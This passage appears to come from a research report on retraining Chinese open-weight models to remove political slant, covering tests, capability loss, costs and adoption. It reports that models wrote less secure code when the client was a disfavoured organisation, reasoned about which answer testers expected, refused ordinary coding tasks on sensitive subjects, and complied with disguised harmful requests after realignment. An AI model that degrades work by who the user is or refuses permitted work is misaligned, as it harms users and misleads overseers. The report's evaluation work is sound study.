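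The choice of instructions for a test therefore matters, even if it seems harmless. If an American company tests a realigned model with its usual instructions, which mention the company's location, the results may look better than what a user in Nairobi would get from the same weights with no instructions.

Results also sometimes changed substantially when Ozerov required a yes or no answer, and models more often reasoned about which response the tester expected. When he ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, which lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, they typically refused less often and were less likely to endorse official positions. A model's score as a chatbot is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave as an agent.

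The score also depends on how refusals are counted. Vals AI lets readers count them as 0 or +1, or leave them out. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions, endorses the official position on 30 and criticises the government on 10. Its average is 0.2 if refusals count as 0, 0.8 if they count as +1, and 0.5 if they are left out. An edit that only turned refusals into official talking points would make this model look worse by the first method but wouldn't change its score by the second. Most recent Chinese models that Vals AI tested rarely refuse, but DeepSeek's latest still often does, so rankings that include it depend on how refusals are counted.

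Ozerov also tested Qwen models that others had fine-tuned to reduce the lean. Some leaned less and endorsed official positions less often, but the starting model's lean could still "creep out". This is some of the most useful evidence on realignment because it doesn't come from a company reporting on its own modified model. It also fits the results on language and context. A plausible explanation, which the test doesn't establish, is that training examples usually come in one or two languages and a single format, so a lean that has disappeared there may survive elsewhere.

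### Why a free answer may still be wrong

Once a model stops refusing, it gives the answer its training makes most likely. That answer may be a government's account or, as with Frank's edited Qwen3-8B, made up. Interpretic itself warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

The government's positions almost disappeared from Arete's answers, but its average score for factual accuracy rose only from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. Nous Research used only supervised fine-tuning, on answers from Inkling, an open-weight model made by Thinking Machines Lab. If Inkling's answers on these subjects lacked detail or were wrong, Arete would have learned to write similar ones. Nous Research tested both Arete and the original model with the randomness in word choice turned off, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much the answers might vary in normal use.

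The 2026 honesty study by Casademunt and colleagues uses a better measure of accuracy. A judge model compares each answer with a list of facts and records whether the answer mentions, omits or contradicts each one. For a question with 20 listed facts, one answer might mention 4 and omit the other 16, while another mentions 12 and contradicts 3. The second answer is more informative but less trustworthy, and a single accuracy score could rate them the same. The researchers also collected ten answers to every question, because Qwen3's answers vary.

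They tried instructions to be honest, examples of truthful answers, honesty training, steering, and copies of the models that other people had ablated to remove refusals. No technique removed all the false answers. One technique that got past refusals made the smaller of their two Qwen3 models state more true facts but also more false ones. Counting only refusals would have missed the increase in false statements. The strongest techniques also worked on a later version of R1 and on Qwen3.5-397B, so larger models also contain suppressed facts.

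Their list of facts came from 20 answers per question by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They kept a fact if it appeared at least three times and a Google model confirmed it, so a fact counts as true here if two American models agree on it. That is reasonable for the symbols people use to remember Tiananmen, but a human expert should check the list on subjects where American models might make the same mistake.

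Casademunt and colleagues also found a cheap way to decide which answers an expert should read first. The censored models, when asked to judge whether their own answers were false, did nearly as well as an uncensored one. An adopter could use this method to flag suspicious answers in a language or subject it knows poorly, after confirming that realignment hasn't weakened the model's ability to judge them.

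### Measuring what the model forgot

Machine-learning researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during further training "forgetting". CapTrack, by Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, widens the term to cover any systematic drift from the released model. It groups existing tests by what a model can do, what it does by default, and whether it follows a required format. For example, a ministry's model might still be able to summarise a law but start adding unrequested warnings, or return a form that the ministry's software can't read, and a test of legal knowledge wouldn't detect either change.

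CapTrack reports changes relative to the starting model instead of absolute scores. According to the lab's summary, model families differed and no remedy prevented drift in all of them, so an adopter who gets a good result on Llama still needs to test Qwen.

Running every test after each round of training is expensive, so the lab uses a method called Scales++ to choose a small set of questions. On one public collection of benchmarks, 0.5 per cent of the questions predicted full scores with an average error of 2.9 per cent. With an error of that size, the lab would notice a collapse in scores but might miss a loss of one point. Asking the same questions before and after training should cancel part of the error.

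The small Snowdon model did well on CapTrack. Its scores in three of the five categories stayed within 0.6 points of the starting model's, and the only change larger than the variation between repeated runs was a gain of 2.07 points in knowledge and code. The lab says the general capability of both Snowdon models is within a point of the starting models'.

Chen and colleagues ran a wider set of tests. The table gives some of their scores, in per cent, for the two original Qwen models and the Snowdon models derived from them.

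| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Large Snowdon | Qwen3.6-35B | Small Snowdon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.8 | 35.6 |
| Legal work as an agent | 70.6 | 56.3 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 89.2 | 87.7 |

The large model's average on the 22 tests that don't concern safety or values rose from 74.3 to 74.5, but only because it gained 21.6 points on the long-document test. Without that test, the average falls from 75.3 to 74.5. Changing a model's politics is unlikely to have taught it to read long documents, and the small model shows no such gain, so the gain may be due to how the original model handled the test.

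Both averages support the claim of "within a point", but larger losses on some tasks don't show up in them. The large model lost 14 points on legal work as an agent, and between 8 and 9 points on research tasks in both law and tax. Those losses would matter far more to a law firm than the average. The small model lost 4.2 points on Chen and colleagues' coding test, even though its score for knowledge and code rose on CapTrack. An adopter who needs a coding assistant should test the model on their own code before trusting either figure.

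### Dangerous requests

The lab reports that realignment lowered the small model's refusal rate on unsafe requests by 0.8 points, to about 98 per cent. According to FriendliAI's copy of the model card, a public model whose refusals had been removed scored 1.5 per cent on the same test, so the test does detect the loss of refusals, which is the damage an adopter fears most.

Chen and colleagues' results for the large model are much less reassuring. Its score for adversarial testing fell by 17 points and its score for robustness by more than 24, while the small model lost only about 1.5 points on each. A model can keep refusing plain requests but comply when someone disguises one or argues with it, as Goyal and Daumé found with steered models, so the 0.8-point fall is not good evidence of how the large model behaves under attack. The gap between the two models may reflect improvements in the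 method, since the large Snowdon is version 1.0 and the small one is version 1.1.

The loss may be repairable. The large Thomson model went through the same kind of realignment, followed by much more work, and scored 93.4 on adversarial testing.

### Coding and other ordinary work

A model's political training can also affect its work on nonpolitical tasks. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports a test by Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models. Hirundo repeatedly asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B to build the same web service, with accounts, logins and storage for private text, and changed only the phrase in the instructions that identified the client. It then attacked each app with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark.

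Hirundo built 190 apps for each named client and 380 for neutral clients. At least one attack succeeded against 70 per cent of the apps for an American defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private text, compared with about a third for neutral clients. In a smaller set of 70 apps per client, where the prompts also asked for secure code, attacks succeeded against 74 per cent of the American contractor's apps and 59 per cent of the neutral clients'.

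If almost all of the apps ran, the 11-point gap between the two contractors is a little over twice its standard error of about 5 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 40 tries. That is decent evidence for one comparison, but Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the result is weak evidence about the other ten. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, adds that even the best case failed more than half the time, so anyone who uses this code needs other safeguards whoever the client is.

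Hirundo then trained the model further to unlearn its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. On the company's own 500-question test, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4.0 per cent. The three gaps in code security were no longer statistically significant, but this does not show that they had gone, because a real gap of 5 points would usually go undetected in samples of this size. One significant gap remained, between the American contractor and a neutral client, which Hirundo interprets as a response to the type of organisation rather than its country. On ten other programming tasks, the modified model wrote working apps and exploitable apps about as often as the original.

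Luria says the experiment proves that the gaps come from the weights. Hirundo ran the model itself, so a filter in Alibaba's hosted service can't be responsible. Whether removing the political alignment closed the gaps is less clear. Hirundo compared the modified model only with the original, not with a copy that had received a similar amount of unrelated training. Any further training might have weakened the effect of the client's name. Hirundo also acknowledges that it can't tell whether anyone created the gaps on purpose.

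By 1 November 2026, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* had found no third-party replication of Hirundo's or Interpretic's results. Earlier work is consistent with them but did not run the same test. The consultancy Booz Allen found more security flaws in the code of three out of four Chinese models when the prompt named the American government as the client. Hirundo took one of its neutral clients, a football fan club, from Booz Allen. Booz Allen calls its finding a snapshot from a single experiment, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote vulnerable code 27 per cent of the time when a request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19 per cent without such a trigger. But Lawfare points out that the 27 per cent applies to only one scenario, an industrial control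 system in Tibet.

The models Booz Allen tested also refused outright to do some coding tasks that touched on subjects Beijing treats as off limits. Average refusal rates ranged from 8 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80 per cent for MiniMax M2.5, with Qwen3-Coder at 54 per cent. A test with only political questions would miss these refusals.

Vals AI also found slant in routine tasks. Some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. A translator or a travel company might pass these terms on without noticing.

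Many systems use a small decision model to determine what the main model may answer, search for or do, so a well-realigned main model can still be restricted by a decision model that nobody has realigned. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports another Hirundo test, which used 496 matched pairs of requests. On a 100-point scale, a Qwen-based decision model from Perplexity rated requests about China 16 points more worthy of restriction than similar requests about other places. Hirundo's patches reduced this bias in 17 such models by 46 to 82 per cent. The adopter therefore has to test the whole system, not just the model it paid to change.

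### What an outside audit must include

An auditor has to write new questions and keep them private until the test is over. Anyone can train on Pan and Xu's questions or the 803 prompts Nous Research released, so a good score on either becomes less informative with time. The auditor should also download the weights and run the original and modified models side by side, in each language users write in, with and without instructions that name a country. People who know the subject need to read a sample of the answers, including some that the judge model passed, because the judge is most likely to overlook omissions and made-up claims stated confidently.

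Some questions should be about other countries, including the adopter's own. Nous Research says it trained Arete to "reinforce Western values". Arete would get a perfect score on a test that counts only answers repeating Chinese government positions, even if it now repeated US government positions just as often.

To check safety, the auditor needs to test the model with disguised and persistent requests as well as plain ones. To check ordinary work, the auditor needs to run the adopter's real tasks, changing only the client's name or country, and repeat them enough times to detect a difference that would matter. With failure rates like those in Hirundo's test, reliably detecting a 5-percentage-point gap would take about 1,500 apps per client, roughly eight times as many as Hirundo built.

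The auditor should publish the answers as well as the scores, so that someone who defines balance differently can rescore the answers. Nous Research has made this easier than most by releasing its weights, test and training data together. Vals AI has come closest to an outside audit of realigned Qwen models, but it measured their political lean, not the effect of fine-tuning on their safety or general ability.

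## What the whole job costs and who can afford it

An adopter pays for some parts of realignment once and for others every time it changes the starting model. The total bill is

Total = *S* + *n*(*D* + *C* + *V*) + *mH*

*S* is the cost of the set-up that the adopter can reuse, which consists of a written target, a list of sensitive topics, software and tests. *n* is the number of starting models the adopter realigns, and each one costs *D* for training data, *C* for compute and *V* for checking. *H* is the monthly cost of hosting the finished model, which means keeping it available to users, and *m* is the number of months. Each cost includes the wages of the people who do that work.

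The price of a final training run, which developers often quote, is only part of *C*, and for realignment it is usually the smallest part.

### Compute for a model the size of R1

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per word fragment for each parameter the model uses, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights. R1 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one fragment.

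Microsoft trained its version of R1 on about 460,000 examples. If each one is 1,500 fragments long, including the written reasoning, that makes 690 million fragments, and the run takes

6 × 37 billion × 690 million ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

A chip performing 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 30 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, would need about 510,000 seconds, or 142 GPU-hours.

Chen and colleagues put the final run of the large Thomson model at under $450,000 and 87,842 GPU-hours on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or at most $5.12 per GPU-hour. All the estimates below use $5, which is probably too high for older chips like the H100. At that price, the R1 run costs about $710.

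The two least certain assumptions are the length of the examples and the speed of the chips. Reasoning models often write much more than the assumed 1,500 fragments, and mixtures of experts are hard to train efficiently. With 5,000 fragments per example and chips running at a fifth of the assumed speed, the run would cost about $11,800, which many organisations could still afford.

Generating the examples may cost more than training on them. Featherless AI, a hosting company, lists output from the small Snowdon model at $4, presumably per million fragments. At that rate, 690 million fragments would cost $2,760, and generating five candidate answers to each prompt would cost $13,800. R1 is a much larger model, so its output could well be more expensive.

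### Renting a cluster for an hour's work

The chips also need enough memory to hold the model while they train it. To update every weight, the software typically keeps 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the next adjustment to it, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the training. For R1 that comes to 10.7 terabytes. The table shows the minimum number of chips for different kinds of work on R1, assuming 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 and 180 on a B200.

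| Work on R1 | Bytes per parameter | Memory (terabytes) | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating every weight | 16 | 10.7 | 135 | 60 |
| Training a LoRA correction | 2 | 1.3 | 17 | 8 |
| Running the model, for example to test an edit | 1 | 0.7 | 9 | 4 |

Real jobs need more memory than this because they also have to store activations. But engineers can use fewer chips by moving some of the numbers to ordinary computer memory, which slows the run.

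With 135 chips, the 142 GPU-hours of training would take little more than an hour. But few adopters can rent 135 connected chips for just an hour. Servers usually hold eight chips each, so the adopter needs 17 servers, or 136 chips. If the provider rents them out by the week, the adopter pays about $114,000 (136 chips × 168 hours × $5 per GPU-hour), though the training uses only $710 worth of GPU time.

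The provider may also have no such cluster to rent. Chen and colleagues found that the number of connected servers available in one place limited their training more than the total supply of chips did. Chips in different data centres are no substitute, because they have to exchange data constantly during training. Thomson Reuters worked with several cloud companies and moved its training between regions several times to follow the available capacity. A large company can do this much more easily than a university that wants a cluster for one week.

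The choice of method therefore depends partly on the hardware an adopter can get. Editing R1 or training it with LoRA takes two or three servers, which many universities already have or can rent at short notice. An adopter might reasonably pick LoRA for that reason alone, even if updating every weight would work slightly better.

Moving files can add a surprising amount to the bill. Thomson Reuters keeps its models and data with one cloud company and rents chips from another, and the first company charges for data that leaves its cloud. According to Chen and colleagues, keeping a copy of each file next to the chips avoided more than $1.4 million in such charges between February and August 2026. That figure assumes a hypothetical alternative in which every process fetches its own copy, so they wouldn't really have spent that money. It implies a price of about 9 cents a gigabyte. At that price,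 moving one copy of Qwen3.5-397B, at two bytes per parameter, costs about $70. If two servers each fetched a fresh copy for each of 201 trial edits, the charge would reach about $28,000.

### What experts and readers cost

If an expert earns $60 an hour and spends 30 minutes per preference pair correcting the model's answer and checking the sources, 2,000 pairs take 1,000 hours and cost $60,000, about 85 times as much as the R1 training run.

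Nobody has established that 2,000 pairs are enough. Perplexity trained on 40,000 prompts, and having experts answer that many at 15 minutes each would cost $600,000. But if a model drafts good answers and the expert needs only five minutes to approve each one, 2,000 pairs cost $10,000. The quality of the drafts therefore affects the total cost far more than the price of chips does.

Snowdon's makers had experts in politics, international relations, history and law write all the contentious issues. Chen and colleagues recognise that other organisations may struggle to do the same, and suggest that the work could be carefully automated. That would reduce *D* to the price of computing, but nobody would then check for the slants of the models that wrote the issues.

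The $60 is a guess. A graduate student might do the work for half as much and a lawyer for several times more. For a language with fewer speakers, finding anyone qualified may matter more than the wage.

Checking also costs far less in machine time than in human time. The strict test that Snowdon's makers built has 121,900 prompts. At 1,000 fragments per answer and $4 per million fragments, generating all the answers costs about $490, or $980 if the adopter also tests the starting model. Grading the answers with a judge model adds to this, but probably not by much. A person who spent five minutes on each answer would need about 10,000 hours, at a cost of $610,000.

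An adopter can afford to have people read only a sample of the answers. Having two people read the same 500 answers, at ten minutes an answer, costs $10,000 per language. If 5 per cent of those answers are bad, the true rate is probably between 3 and 7 per cent. That is precise enough to reject a poor model, but the sample could easily miss a fault that affects only one subject.

### Hosting costs more than training

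An adopter can pay a hosting company for each answer or rent chips by the hour. Featherless AI lists the small Snowdon model at $0.40 for input and $4 for output, again presumably per million fragments. If a newspaper's readers ask it 10,000 questions a day, each using 1,000 fragments of input and 500 of output, the newspaper pays $24 a day, or $8,760 a year. Renting one B200 around the clock costs $43,800 a year, so it only makes sense at about five times as much traffic.

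The Hugging Face page for Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Snowdon1.0-Large* listed no inference provider, so an adopter has to find its own chips. The page gives the model's size as 403 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fit on four B200s with room left for users' conversations, and four B200s cost $175,000 a year.

Switching the chips off outside office hours would cut this to about $42,000, if the provider rents by the hour and the model loads quickly. But Chen and colleagues report that large models often took 20 minutes or more to start on their servers. Their engineers reduced this to about five minutes for most models, partly by keeping the weights in memory instead of on disk.

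Running one's own servers can save a modest amount of money at high volume. Thomson Reuters' system processed 370 billion fragments between April and August 2026. Chen and colleagues spent 19.7 per cent less hosting GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, than outside providers would have charged. An adopter with light traffic would lose more than that saving on idle chips. Chen and colleagues accept that a managed service may well be cheaper overall, and say they run their own mainly to be independent of suppliers.

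### Snowdon's 210 GPU-hours

Snowdon is the only realigned model in these sections with a detailed breakdown of compute use, which Chen and colleagues list separately from Thomson's. For the large model, the edit used 16 B200s for 80 minutes, and preference training used 64 for just under three hours. Together they took 210 GPU-hours, or about $1,050 at $5 per GPU-hour. The small model took 49 GPU-hours, or about $250.

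These figures probably leave out most of the experiments. Snowdon's makers tried 201 versions of the edit, but the entry for this stage is labelled as a single "trial". If the entry covered the whole search, each trial on the small model would have lasted 4.5 seconds, which seems too short to generate and judge up to 207 answers. If the entry covers one trial, the search on the large model took about 4,300 GPU-hours. Trying all 32 combinations of settings for preference training would have taken another 6,000 GPU-hours.

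On that reading, compute cost about $52,000 for the large model and about $9,600 for the small one. The actual cost could be lower if the team chose its settings on the small model and reused them, or higher if it ran all 32 combinations on several edited versions.

Staff time cost more than either. Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Joel Hron, said that a joint team from the company and Imperial College adapted Qwen over several months, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. Five people working for four months at $10,000 a month each would cost $200,000. The team's size and pay are not public, but any plausible figures would put the cost far above $1,050. Repeating Snowdon from the beginning would probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

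Snowdon's makers have published their method, so a team that follows them can skip some of this work. It would still need engineers who can adapt the method to a different model.

### What Thomson's $40 million paid for

Thomson Reuters built its Thomson models on top of Snowdon and released them in August 2026. Chen and colleagues estimate that development cost about $40 million in total, including staff, computing, payments to experts and contracts with other companies. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Thomson Reuters spends $40 million to build proprietary AI model* that the company spent this money over two years. The technical team never had more than three dozen people, and no experiment used more than 368 B200s at a time. The team finished both Thomson models three months after its first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B.

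Those three months are hard to reconcile with the several months Hron gave for Snowdon alone. The team may have begun the realignment work on an earlier Qwen model or done several stages at once.

The $450,000 for the final run is about 1 per cent of the $40 million. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the money went on reusable research, engineering and experiments, which fall mainly under *S* in the formula. The table breaks down the large model's compute by stage, with costs at $5 per GPU-hour.

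| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Realignment (Snowdon) | 210 | $1,050 |
| Continued pre-training on law, news and general text | 36,337 | $182,000 |
| Preference training | 1,002 | $5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, including judge models | 50,504 | $253,000 |

Realignment accounts for about a quarter of 1 per cent of these hours. Nearly all the rest went on teaching the model professional knowledge and how to do long research tasks with tools. Training the small model in a similar way took 35,207 GPU-hours, according to Thomson Reuters' *Thomson-1.0-Small*. For testing, experts prepared more than 11,000 questions for the company's own benchmarks, mostly on legal work and tax. At 30 minutes per question and $60 an hour, preparing them would cost $330,000.

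An adopter who only wants to change a model's values needs little of this. The $40 million is therefore a very loose upper limit on the cost of realignment.

The $1,050 is a poor lower limit, because the later stages also improved the model's values. Thomson's reinforcement learning included a reward for following the Public AI Constitution. The large model's score on Chen and colleagues' test of political neutrality rose from 85.3 as Snowdon to 97.3 as Thomson. Its adversarial testing score, which had dropped sharply during realignment, mostly recovered. An adopter who stops at Snowdon saves the cost of the later stages but gets a less neutral model that is easier to manipulate.

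Some of that repair may be cheap. Thomson's first round of preference training included safety examples and was meant to restore abilities that earlier stages had weakened. It took about 400 GPU-hours, or $2,000. But Chen and colleagues did not apply that round to Snowdon on its own, and reinforcement learning may have contributed more to the repair.

Thomson Reuters also started with assets that the $40 million doesn't include. Its training pairs drew on expert-written material that, according to its model card, "no annotation budget could reproduce" at scale. A ministry that wanted a model as good at law as Thomson's could spend $40 million and still fall short. This matters less for realignment alone, since the necessary facts about Tiananmen or Xinjiang are mostly in public sources.

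Jonathan Schwarz, who led the project, contrasts this approach with training a model from scratch, which he suggests might produce something competitive for a billion dollars. Silverman reports the company's view that other organisations could now build advanced models without the resources of the largest developers. On price alone, that is true for a wealthy government or a large company. Most universities and newspapers can afford neither $40 million nor a billion, so it is more useful to them that changing a model's values costs much less than the rest of the work.

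### A volunteer, a university and a ministry

The next table applies the formula to three adopters. It assumes engineers cost $10,000 a month, experts $60 an hour and B200s $5 an hour. Checking costs $10,000 per language, as above. The university and the ministry host their models for a year, while the volunteer uploads the weights and leaves users to run them.

| Item | Volunteer: 27 billion parameters, one language | University: 400 billion parameters, one language | Ministry: one trillion parameters, ten languages |
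|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Unpaid | $60,000 (two engineers, three months) | $300,000 (five engineers, six months) |
| Data | 250 unpaid hours (500 pairs) | $60,000 (2,000 pairs) | $600,000 (2,000 pairs per language) |
| Compute | $1,000 (8 chips, one day) | $54,000 (64 chips, one week) | $323,000 (96 chips, four weeks) |
| Checking | Unpaid | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Hosting for a year | None | $175,000 (4 chips) | $701,000 (16 chips) |
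| Total in money | $1,000 | $359,000 | $2.0 million |

The volunteer can pay for the compute. Updating every weight of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 432 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one server, and a LoRA correction fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. One pass through 20,000 examples of 1,500 fragments each takes about 4.5 GPU-hours, so a day on eight chips is enough for many failed attempts. Eric Hartford's work shows that a very small team can do this. Featherless' *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-27B* (2026) credits him with developing a model of this size, which appeared in March. No account of its cost is available.

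The volunteer cannot pay other people to help. They can write pairs only on subjects they know and in languages they speak, and without a second reader they will miss their own mistakes. They also can't test the model against a determined attacker for weeks, or promise to keep it running for a newspaper that comes to depend on it.

A university can probably cover set-up, data and checking from a research grant. It may get the data for less, because it employs historians and linguists and can ask graduate students to help. The 64 chips are harder to get. A week of them costs $54,000, which matches the estimate for Snowdon's full search only if no chip is idle. A university that can't get 64 connected chips could use LoRA or stop after the edit, and accept that more slanted answers will remain.

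A university is less likely to keep paying for hosting than for anything else. Research grants end, and hosting costs $175,000 a year, more than one engineer's wages at the rate assumed here. The sensible course is to publish the weights and run the model only for tests, leaving anyone who wants to use it to pay for hosting.

The ministry has the money, at least in a rich or middle-income country, but may not be able to find the hardware and engineers it needs. Updating a trillion parameters at 16 bytes each takes 16 terabytes of memory, or 12 connected servers with eight B200 GPUs each. The ministry also has to hire engineers who could earn much more at an AI company. If it has to keep citizens' questions inside the country, it needs chips there too, regardless of their price elsewhere.

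Compared with the university's project, the larger model adds about $795,000 to the ministry's bill and the nine extra languages add about $630,000. If the ministry chose a 400-billion-parameter model with the university's compute and hosting, its total would fall to about $1.2 million, including $700,000 for data and checking. Translation could cut the cost of the data from $600,000 to $240,000 if experts wrote 2,000 pairs in one language and translators, also paid $60 an hour, spent ten minutes adapting each pair to each of the other nine. That estimate excludes any questions specific to those nine languages.

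These totals depend heavily on the assumptions. Doubling the engineers' pay would add $300,000 to the ministry's bill, and renting chips at $3 an hour would cut it by about $410,000. But no reasonable change would bring the ministry's cost near the volunteer's or near $40 million.

A newspaper can spend far less than any of these institutions if it accepts somebody else's choice of values. Featherless AI lists the small Snowdon model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and modify it for free. The newspaper can use the model unchanged and skip *S*, *D* and *C*. It pays about $8,760 for a year's hosting at the traffic assumed earlier and $10,000 to check the answers in its own language, less than $19,000 in all. But if the check shows that the model handles an important subject badly, the newspaper must accept the fault or pay for the items it skipped.

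### Paying again for each new model

The small Snowdon model, a version of Qwen3.6, appeared on Featherless on 31 July 2026. By October, Interpretic and Nous Research were already realigning Qwen3.8. An adopter who takes three months to realign a model can therefore finish just as its successor comes out.

The second round costs less than the first because the written target, the list of topics, the software and most of the tests can be reused. The experts' answers can be reused too, unless events have made them out of date. Chen and colleagues applied parts of their process to several starting models and expect later rounds to take much less than three months.

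The adopter has to redo other work for each new model. A direction Frank found in one model had no useful effect on another, so the adopter needs a new edit and a new search for the best settings. The rejected answers in the preference pairs should come from the new model, since it may not make the old one's mistakes. People also have to read a fresh sample of answers, because a new model can fail on subjects the last one handled well.

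Suppose each further model takes one month of work from the same engineers (half the team at the university, the full team at the ministry), a fifth as many new pairs as before, and the same amount of compute and checking.

| Cost | University | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| First model, without hosting | $184,000 | $1.3 million |
| Each further model | $86,000 | $593,000 |
| Year with one model, including hosting | $359,000 | $2.0 million |
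| Year with three models, including hosting | $531,000 | $3.2 million |

Compute makes up more than half the cost of each further model for both institutions, although it was a much smaller share for the first. The engineers may be able to reduce the compute cost by starting the search from the settings that worked last time. The volunteer spends perhaps another $1,000 and many more evenings. Time limits the volunteer more than money does, because a volunteer who loses interest after the second release leaves users with an ageing model.

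An adopter can also skip releases. A ministry that uses its model to summarise letters may not notice that a better one exists, and realigning once every two years would keep its average cost low. A newspaper that uses a model for research or coding would notice quickly, and its staff might switch to the new release, which still has the developer's values.

Chen and colleagues propose a third option, in which the adopter keeps improving its own model instead of going back to the developer's latest. They argue that after a few rounds the original model would hardly matter. The adopter would not have to change the values from scratch each time, but it would have to produce the gains in ability that it now gets free from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Thomson's training made up for as much as seven months of progress by other developers, at the cost of the final run and much of the $40 million behind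 it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether repeated rounds would build up unwanted changes until the adopter had to return to a fresh model and pay for realignment again.

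## Which versions reach users around the world

A realigned model changes what people read only if they use it instead of the original, and few people seem to. In October 2025, the Hugging Face page for Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 showed 284 downloads in the previous month. In June 2026, the page for Snowdon 1.0 Large, from the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab, showed 33. Meanwhile, unmodified Chinese models became the models developers build on most often.

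### How many people start from a Chinese model

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. Between November 2023 and March 2026, people downloaded these models 2.04 billion times, and 1.15 billion of those downloads were of Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama. The report also counts derived models with more than five downloads, leaving out copies repackaged to run on personal computers. Of those published in February 2026, 70 per cent started from a Chinese model, up from 10 per cent in November 2023.

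Other counts give different shares. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute 17.1 per cent of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025 to Chinese developers and 15.8 per cent to American ones. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share over a later year at 41 per cent. In *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) reports on a think tank's study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026. Nearly half started from Chinese models, up from 22 per cent in 2025.

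OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many inference providers, measures use instead of downloads. Its latest figures, reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), include closed models such as Claude and GPT.

| What the figure counts | Period | Chinese share (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Hugging Face downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
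| Hugging Face downloads | Year to spring 2026 | 41 | Hugging Face |
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56 | Lambert and Brand |
| New derived models | February 2026 | 70 | Lambert and Brand |
| New models from South Korean accounts | January to August 2026 | 49.3 | Ma |
| Text processed on OpenRouter, leading open models | January 2026 | 72.7 | Lambert and Brand |
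| Text processed on OpenRouter, all models | Week to 22 November 2026 | At least 53 | Yicai Global |

Much of the gap between 17.1 and 41 per cent probably comes from timing. By Lambert and Brand's count, the cumulative total for Chinese models grew almost twelvefold in the year to March 2026.

Press reports in August 2026 put Qwen's downloads at 3 billion. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes this as the total for six months, but *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from China's trade promotion council, describes it as the cumulative total for all platforms. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2.05 billion downloads in 2026, Google's models 418 million and Meta's 227 million. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 models have been derived from Qwen, while Constellation Research quotes 151,448 from Hugging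 Face's August report, with about 200 more appearing every day.

### What a download count misses

Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download. Bots and automated software tests request the same files repeatedly, which inflates the totals, especially for small models. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts as one download, and downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, are not counted. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

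These errors matter most when the count is small. Snowdon's 33 downloads could have come from 33 interested organisations or from one engineer's test script. Download counts also exclude people who use a realigned model inside a product. Thomson Reuters' customers, for example, can use Thomson, a descendant of Snowdon, without downloading anything.

Downloads are best compared between models of similar size, because small models account for most of them. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads ever made from Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for 1 per cent. MAI-DS-R1 and the large Snowdon are both well above 100 billion, so the right comparisons are with DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen3.5-397B in the same months. The average for Qwen's 460 or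 so models, about 635,000 downloads each a month on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, is a less fair comparison because it includes small models.

Most models on the site get fewer downloads than either. The AI Wire reports that 85.6 per cent of them have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, so MAI-DS-R1's 284 in one month was well above the usual level. The Snowdon figure dates from before the lab had said much about the model. In June the model's Hugging Face page had no description, and the Public AI Constitution and the Thomson models appeared only in August.

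### Where a realigned version drops out

A librarian in Nairobi who wants to ask an AI model about Xinjiang might run a model on her laptop, use an app, or type the question into her library's software. In each case, someone else has usually decided which models she can choose from.

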